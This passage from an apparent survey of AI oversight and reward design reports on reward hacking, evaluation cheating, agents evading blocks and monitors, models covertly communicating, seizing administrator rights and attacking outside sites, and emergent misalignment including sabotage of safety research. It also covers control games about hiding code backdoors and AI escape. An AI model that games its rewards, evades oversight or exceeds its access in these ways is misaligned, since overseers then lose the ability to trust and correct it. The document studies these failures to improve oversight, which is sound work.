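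Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, is similar, but the person and the previous round's model work out an answer together instead of judging one. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, the model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The next model is trained to produce the combined answer directly, then becomes the assistant in the following round. This works only if people can split the question into parts the current assistant can handle, and errors in its answers carry over into the training data.

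In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used a typical version in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Each debater made its case over three rounds and could read everything said so far, while the judge saw the transcript but not the source text. The judge's verdict can then serve as a label. Each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case, so the judge does not have to find them unaided. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

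### Rubrics and tests

Critiques and debate help a judge reach an overall verdict. Rubrics divide the verdict into smaller questions, and they have become a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers. Where a test can settle the matter, as in programming, the reward can simply be 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. For open-ended tasks, the score comes from an AI judge's verdicts on the weighted criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula that also covers undesired criteria:

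score = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Undesired criteria have negative weights, but the formula uses their absolute values and awards those points when a response doesn't meet the criteria. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the correct dose, 2 for advising a check-up and −3 for a false claim about side effects. A response with only the correct dose scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. A response with the dose, the advice and the false claim scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the rubric had no criterion for the false claim, the scores would be 5/7 = 0.71 and 7/7 = 1, and training would favour the worse response.

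Judges also mark criteria incorrectly. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly refused credit for 6.8%, compared with the majority vote of three frontier models. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% and wrongly refused only 1.0%. Lenient errors like these are the ones a policy can exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits from their training runs into three types:

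- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something the response had left unstated as if it were there.
- In 29.4%, the response matched the general topic or a related idea but not the precise claim.

The weaker training judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions and stayed stable during training. A developer can therefore plan for these errors. Criteria of the form "A and B" accounted for 32.9% of the wrong credits because the judge gave credit when only one half was met, so splitting them into separate criteria should help.

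A better judge cannot make up for a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a starting model with the version that had been trained on medical questions against the stronger judge. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a 7-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. If the panel was biased against long answers, that could explain part of this, but the researchers also counted the claims in the responses and found that incorrect ones became more common.

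They suspect that the cause is the rubrics' balance. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the percentage of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. They present this as a correlation, because they did not train a policy on a rebalanced rubric.

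### Which errors a policy finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a judge to watch a policy find them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a 27-billion-parameter judge and added a 0.5 bonus to the score whenever a response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a tone of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a particular format. They also tracked the score without the bonus to see when the two diverged.

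The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it took 116 steps to exploit the chosen words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. The order matched how often each feature had appeared in successful responses during the first 60 steps. Responses with the chosen words were slightly more likely than others to succeed, while responses with self-praise were much less likely to. If a feature often accompanies good work, as length does, training reinforces it from the start, and the policy soon learns to get reward from the feature alone.

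Once the policy had found the bonus, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every case except the format. When asked directly, the policy produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with 95–100% for the other features. A more capable policy would presumably produce the format more reliably.

The exploits made the model worse at following instructions. On a strict test of this skill, the starting model scored 31.7, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general test with its own AI judge, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5, so a developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have chosen the wrong model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploits raised the Arena-Hard judge's scores.

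### Revising the rubric

A developer can revise a rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes a method for repairing defects before training, on the grounds that other remedies act during optimisation and leave the defects in place. Repairs made in advance can remove anticipated faults, but the policy may still do something nobody thought to forbid.

Mahmoud and colleagues kept their rubrics fixed and name updating them as a next step. For updates during training, they point to methods that compare pairs of responses and use the differences to revise the criteria. The argument for these methods is that a fixed rubric becomes outdated as the policy changes. Like refitting a reward model, revising a rubric this way can correct a flaw only if whoever compares the responses notices it.

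Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, a change that takes fewer resources. At each training step, they remove a random subset of the criteria and score all responses to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best, improving gold scores on separate benchmarks while keeping the training reward close to that of ordinary training. Dropout probably helps by preventing the policy from relying on a particular combination of criteria, though the reason is not obvious, because random removal reduces the average credit for honest and exploited criteria alike. It cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

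Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training if a rubric's judge is unreliable. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample 10 responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without being told. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier panel's score, while the weaker judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The method needs no outside judge, but it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it would miss anything the rubric omits.

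### How much a capability gap matters

Critiques, debate and rubrics all have to work when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how much weaker a judge can be. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge has to pick the right answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping from a company.

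They gave each model separate Elo ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. They then compared these with its general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots. A lead of 400 points in a game means the stronger player should win about 10 times out of 11. The relationship between general ability and skill at a game was roughly linear, and its slope differed by game and by role.

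When the opponent was 400 points above the overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks answers at random is right half the time. The chance of success generally falls further as the gap widens.

These figures already allow for splitting the gap into steps, as recursive reward modelling does. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Let D be the total gap in general ability and k the opponent's advantage in the game when both players have the same general ability. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the formula of Engels and colleagues simplifies. With n equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is k + D/n, and every step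 has to succeed:

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((k + D/n)/400))]^n

Suppose the gap is 800 points and the game favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability, so k = −400. One step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25% and four steps 33%. With more than four steps, the chance falls because there are more opportunities to fail. If the game is even (k = 0), one step succeeds only 1% of the time and extra steps lower the chance further. Splitting the gap therefore helps only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight for equally capable players.

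Engels and colleagues list several limitations of these simplified games. The opponents were prompted to be deceptive, whereas a policy trained against a judge would have had practice at deceiving it. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. The percentages also do not measure label accuracy, because a monitor who misses an escape loses the whole game, while a judge who misses a bad response makes only one labelling error in a training set.

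Newer tests measure how judge quality affects real training runs, and the results are more encouraging. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the weaker judge with the stronger one, overall quality, as rated by the panel without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions.

### Can the judge improve as fast as the policy?

One reason for optimism is that judges are language models too, so progress in language models improves both the judges and the models they judge. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, skill as an overseer rose faster with general ability than skill as an opponent did. In Debate and Wargames, stronger opponents were hardly more successful. Good judging may not require the largest model either. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier panel 90.4% of the time, against 92.1% for the version six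 times its size. *Confirmation bias* also notes that many researchers have used feedback from small specialised verifiers to improve a strong language model in particular respects. And a model that learns from a weaker judge's labels may not copy all of the judge's mistakes, which researchers study as weak-to-strong generalisation.

Sceptics can answer that the most encouraging training results come from experiments in which the judges had a large advantage. The policies had only 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a panel of three frontier models measured the training judge's errors. A developer training a new frontier model has no stronger panel to use. Even the panel was imperfect, scoring 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with medical and scientific experts. The stronger judge reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. In its best run, the panel still preferred the trained model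 on only 37.6% of prompts when judging without the rubric. A better judge is also more expensive to run on every response, which Mahmoud and colleagues give as one reason why weak judges remain common.

Repeated oversight also gives errors more chances to occur. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if every round had the same chance of failing. With a 5% chance of failure per round and two rounds a year, the probability of having avoided any failure drops to one half after about seven years. Their formula treats a single failure as permanent, but a developer who notices a labelling mistake can often relabel the data and retrain.

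The disagreement is largely about k, the opponent's advantage at equal ability, and whether it grows or shrinks as models improve. The results differed across the four games. Debate became easier for the judge as models improved, whereas in Backdoor Code the opponent gained more from extra ability than the inspector did. The opponent gained because stronger models were better at writing programs that worked, though they were no better at hiding a working flaw. A developer can estimate k for a task with known answers by having successive models play both roles, as Engels and colleagues did. Nobody can score the games on tasks where a right answer cannot yet be told from a convincing one.

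## Finding and repairing flawed objectives in large training runs

The reward in a commercial training run combines many signals, and nobody can check all of them against known answers. The first sign of an error is often strange behaviour in a model that people are already using. The developer then has to reproduce the behaviour, find the signal that rewards it, correct that signal or the training environment, and retrain. Finally, the developer has to check that the model has not learned a different exploit.

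*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) is an unusually full account of one such repair. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI counted how often it used some of its pet words. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of these creatures rose further.

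This time OpenAI found that its optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is on average about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

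OpenAI had applied that reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins increased in nearly the same proportion without the prompt. One likely route was the reuse of model outputs as examples for later supervised training. GPT-5.5's examples contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the mentions. The post gives no figures for a model trained from the start on the corrected reward, so it does not show how well the repair worked.

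### When the exploit moves

Suppose two exploits each make up 1% of the starting policy's outputs, and the reward overrates both by 5 points. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1, each exploit makes up 38% of the optimal policy's outputs. A developer notices the first exploit and corrects its score. After retraining, the first exploit makes up only 0.4% of outputs, but the second has risen to 60%. If the developer counts only the first exploit, they will think the problem is solved, although the total share of exploits has fallen only from 75% to 60%.

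*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes cases at Alibaba and OpenAI. When developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions, the agents tried to get round the block with other commands. At OpenAI, models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other, and later had administrator rights. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the rights, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later the agents were communicating through the same system in a new way, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

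The fixes blocked the exploits OpenAI knew about. But two months of successful exploitation had presumably strengthened the models' tendency to look for exploits, and no change to the environment could undo that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The goblins were mostly harmless, but an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

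In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains model updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals with different weights, covering matters such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

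Two changes to a reward can together make it favour flattery even if neither does so alone. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and user ratings score it 3 points above. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. Two teams then each propose raising the share of ratings by 4 percentage points. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.04 points lower, but with both it scores 0.12 points higher. At β = 0.1, the original reward cuts the odds of flattery to about a seventh of their starting value, while the reward with both changes more than triples them.

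OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible, but neither this post nor the company's first one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

Before launch, the results of OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B tests, where a small number of users tried the new version, OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward signal also came from ratings, so if users tend to rate agreement highly, the same label error raises both the training reward and the test result.

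Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old model is quick because it doesn't require finding out which reward signal was at fault, but it also discards any improvements from the update.

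OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality flaws, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early testing phase for volunteers. Its first post also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of their immediate reactions. That is probably a better proxy, but some people may stay satisfied for years with an assistant that always agrees with them.

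### Damage outside the task

The goblins spread to conversations where OpenAI had never rewarded them, and more serious behaviour can spread too. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. According to Rogero's summary, learning to exploit the reward drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Anthropic then tried to repair the model with ordinary RLHF, which removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Testing the repaired model only in conversation would therefore have missed the remaining problem.

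Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable. A model that exploits it is then following instructions, so training does not reinforce defiance of the developer. The developer also still learns which environments can be exploited. Researchers do not fully understand why the method works, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences.

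*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports similar results. Misalignment rose when models began to exploit their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models with inoculation prompts scored about as well as models that had never exploited anything. The researchers also tried to get the same protection by first training a model on synthetic documents meant to instil the belief that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted the belief and kept to it under adversarial questioning and in debate, but it still became misaligned. Asking a model about its values is therefore a weak test of whether a repair has worked.

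Dubiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional misalignment* that common interventions against emergent misalignment may hide it without removing it, so that it appears only in certain contexts.

In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were exploitable. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for a real run at a company that had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the model attacked systems outside the test to obtain the answers, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. When a test had no visible grader, or offered no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. Unlike the 2025 study, this one found no evidence that the model sabotaged research.

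The same model never made unauthorised attacks before this training. But the training also involved a lot of reinforcement learning, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the exploits from the effect of the reinforcement learning itself. A training run of equal length on repaired environments would separate them.

If exploitation does spread in this way, correcting the reward halfway through a run may be too late, because the policy has already learned the wider behaviour. This supports Gleave's advice to reset the policy to an earlier checkpoint, but the developer has to know when the exploit began.

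### Tests that reject correct work

Automated tests are a common reward for coding tasks, and they can be as flawed as a reward model. The clearest evidence comes from benchmarks, where engineers have reviewed individual tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

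Most of these flaws made the tests reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond the description. One description covers a single fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

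OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for honest progress.

Models could still pass some flawed tests by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which named the parameter that the hidden tests required. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

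OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while reviews by five engineers per task identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the counts omit any faults there.

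If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers found this flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found it in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit by one person, estimated that 15–24% of the cases are unsolvable.

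The coding-tool company Cursor tested models under both the usual set-up and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter set-up. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported that its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro.

These audits examined tests used for evaluation, but the same faults would do more damage in tests used as a training reward. Suppose one in ten honest fixes happens to use the function name a strict test expects. An agent that looks up the original fix passes every time, so training rewards copying ten times as often as honest work. OpenAI's switch to SWE-bench Pro also shows the risk of replacing a faulty proxy with a similar one. Both benchmarks took their tests from old code changes, whose authors wrote each test to check one particular change.

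### How often current models cheat

Models now cheat often enough to spoil measurements of what they can do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

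| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Scoring the attempts as failures means assuming the model could not have done those tasks honestly, and scoring them as successes means assuming it could have. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but several of the longest tasks then have no data, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It based its judgement that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on OpenAI's other benchmark results. OpenAI's lawyers and press team had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change any conclusions because of their review.

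METR was somewhat reassured by how easy the cheating was to see. OpenAI avoids training against the model's reasoning, monitors internal use and had told METR about incidents. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far less bad behaviour, since the model might have learned to evade detection.

Developers report cheating by their own models. According to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that it cheated on some tasks. Anthropic tests its models on coding problems that have no honest solution. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's system card. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without the instruction and 37.5% with it. On impossible computer-use tasks, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's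 rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "no new concerning alignment properties".

Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. Rogero reports that in another METR test, a set of coding tasks called MirrorCode, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

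The security company Gray Swan compares newer models on the same 25 scenarios. Its cheating scores, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself. The wide gap suggests that developers can do a lot about cheating, at least the kinds these scenarios cover. Some models may also score low because they recognise the test, a possibility that worries METR.

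### Automating the repair

Finding and testing a repair takes researchers a long time, and AI agents can now do part of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score before trying again.

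Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the new model closed. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent must improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluators disqualified any method that clearly reduced general ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge or instruction-following. A monitor also rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

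For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the original model in almost every comparison in Petri, an audit that uses simulated adversarial conversations. Agents that optimised against a single benchmark did not find a method that generalised.

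Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and differed only by noise in the scoring, the best score would overstate its method's true quality by about 2.6 standard deviations of that noise.

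The agents found this weakness too. A second monitor checked their work afterwards and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. But the benchmark score is itself a proxy objective, and the agents were optimising it much as a policy optimises a reward model. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

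In a trial closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The attempts aimed to raise this same audit score, so the 65% is more likely to be inflated than a score on an unseen test would be.

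"Mitigated" means reduced, and for some failures a good deal remained. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, the source of many of these failures. If the flawed reward is still in use, it may teach the behaviour again. The agents repaired the finished model without having to find the reward signal responsible, whereas OpenAI had to find it in the goblin case.

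They also started with a name for each failure and benchmarks that measured it. In April 2025 OpenAI had neither a launch test for sycophancy nor a clear warning from its testers, so a team of such agents would have had no score to improve. The first open problem Chen and colleagues list is unknown and rare failures. One of their proposals is to train a model on the records of earlier generations to forecast the next generation's likely failures.

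## What a continuing refinement process requires

The repairs in the previous section fixed known flaws, but later models may develop new ones. A developer therefore needs a way to keep refining the proxy as optimisation grows stronger. Theoretical work on incomplete proxies helps to identify what this requires.

### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an objective that omits part of what the person cares about. The world has L attributes, and the person's utility, the true objective, rises with each of them. The robot's proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes.

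Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true objective is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, which are the easiest to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and no value can fall below zero. As the robot raises the proxy, the values change like this:

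| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.7 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 18 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

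They also identify when optimising an incomplete proxy does unlimited damage. Their condition, compactness, is that for every level of utility, the feasible states above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with a few technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level.

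In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In his example, true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 3, optimisation ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, a clear loss. If both start at 2, the same end state is a slight improvement. Compactness holds in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether the proxy will do harm. It also rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. When Neth compresses the total into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of any two states, the proxy is exactly as harmful as before, but compactness no longer holds.

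He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy fully then leaves the world worse than it was at the start. The content system meets this condition, because its true objective starts at 18 and no feasible state with zero diversity exceeds 17.3. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, so a developer can apply it to one omitted feature at a time.

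These results concern the long run and give no rate of decline. They also apply to some proxies better than others. A rubric with no criterion for conciseness omits an attribute in this sense, whereas a reward model takes the whole response as input and may instead score it wrongly.

### Revising the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. If the robot might do anything that raises the proxy, the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes resources from attributes the proxy omits only to raise those it includes.

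The person needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the content example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, weighted as the person values them, any small move that raises the proxy also raises utility. The person lets the robot make such a move, recalculates the sensitivities and updates the proxy. In the example, revenue and engagement belong in the proxy until all four attributes reach 5, after which diversity and well-being would be more sensitive.

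For the guarantee to hold, the robot must change the state slowly enough to stay where the current proxy is reliable until the next revision. It must also not obstruct the revisions. Even then, progress can stop short of the best state, because the method cannot guarantee further improvement once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied. To guarantee that the robot reaches the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require it to hold every omitted attribute constant.

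Neth objects that choosing the right attributes in every state requires measuring all of them, along with true utility. Anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The objection is strong if the true objective can't be measured, but weaker if measuring it is only expensive. Training needs a score for an enormous number of outputs, while checking whether a new policy is better than the last may take only a few hundred expert judgements.

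Neth's own suggestion needs only that kind of check. The developer optimises the best available proxy until the true objective starts to fall, stops, builds a better proxy and repeats the process. This does not guarantee an improvement, since the true objective might fall immediately, but it prevents a long decline.

### The label budget

Every new version of a reward model needs new judgements. Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, each extra nat of pressure requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. If each round moves the policy one nat further from its starting point than the last, the total must therefore grow 148-fold over five rounds. With 100,000 comparisons to begin with and 1% of responses suiting any given prompt (p = 0.01), the budget looks like this:

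| Extra rounds | Total comparisons | Pressure supported (nats) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1 | 272,000 | 8.6 | 4.1σ |
| 2 | 739,000 | 9.6 | 4.4σ |
| 3 | 2.0 million | 10.6 | 4.6σ |
| 4 | 5.5 million | 11.6 | 4.8σ |
| 5 | 14.8 million | 12.6 | 5.0σ |

The last row has 148 times as many comparisons as the first, but its ceiling is only 29% higher. A developer who instead collects the same number of comparisons each round gains even less. Compared with one round, two rounds support 0.7 nats more pressure, three support 1.1 more and five support 1.6 more. This resembles the plateau that Wolf and colleagues saw after about three rounds, though their plateau may have other causes.

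Refitting breaks the theorem's assumption that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work, but their argument for the data limit still holds if the choice of pairs depends only on earlier judgements. Rewards in their simplified setting are independent, so however the developer picks the next response, its reward is a fresh draw from the same distribution. After M comparisons the developer has seen at most 2M draws, so the same limit applies.

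Choosing comparisons adaptively helps the developer get closer to the ceiling. With 100,000 comparisons, the all-pairs scheme of Aouad and colleagues ranks only 447 responses. A sorting procedure that uses each result to choose the next comparison could rank about 8,000 with the same number, if the labels are noiseless. About 80 of these would suit a given prompt, and the best of 80 is about 2.4σ above average, compared with 1σ under the all-pairs scheme. With sorting, each extra nat requires about three times as many comparisons, rather than about 7.4 times as many.

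A developer can also collect comparisons on the same prompts that the policy will answer, which brings p close to 1. If p starts at 0.01, this supports 4.6 more nats, but it works only once. After that, each nat again needs 2.7 times as many comparisons.

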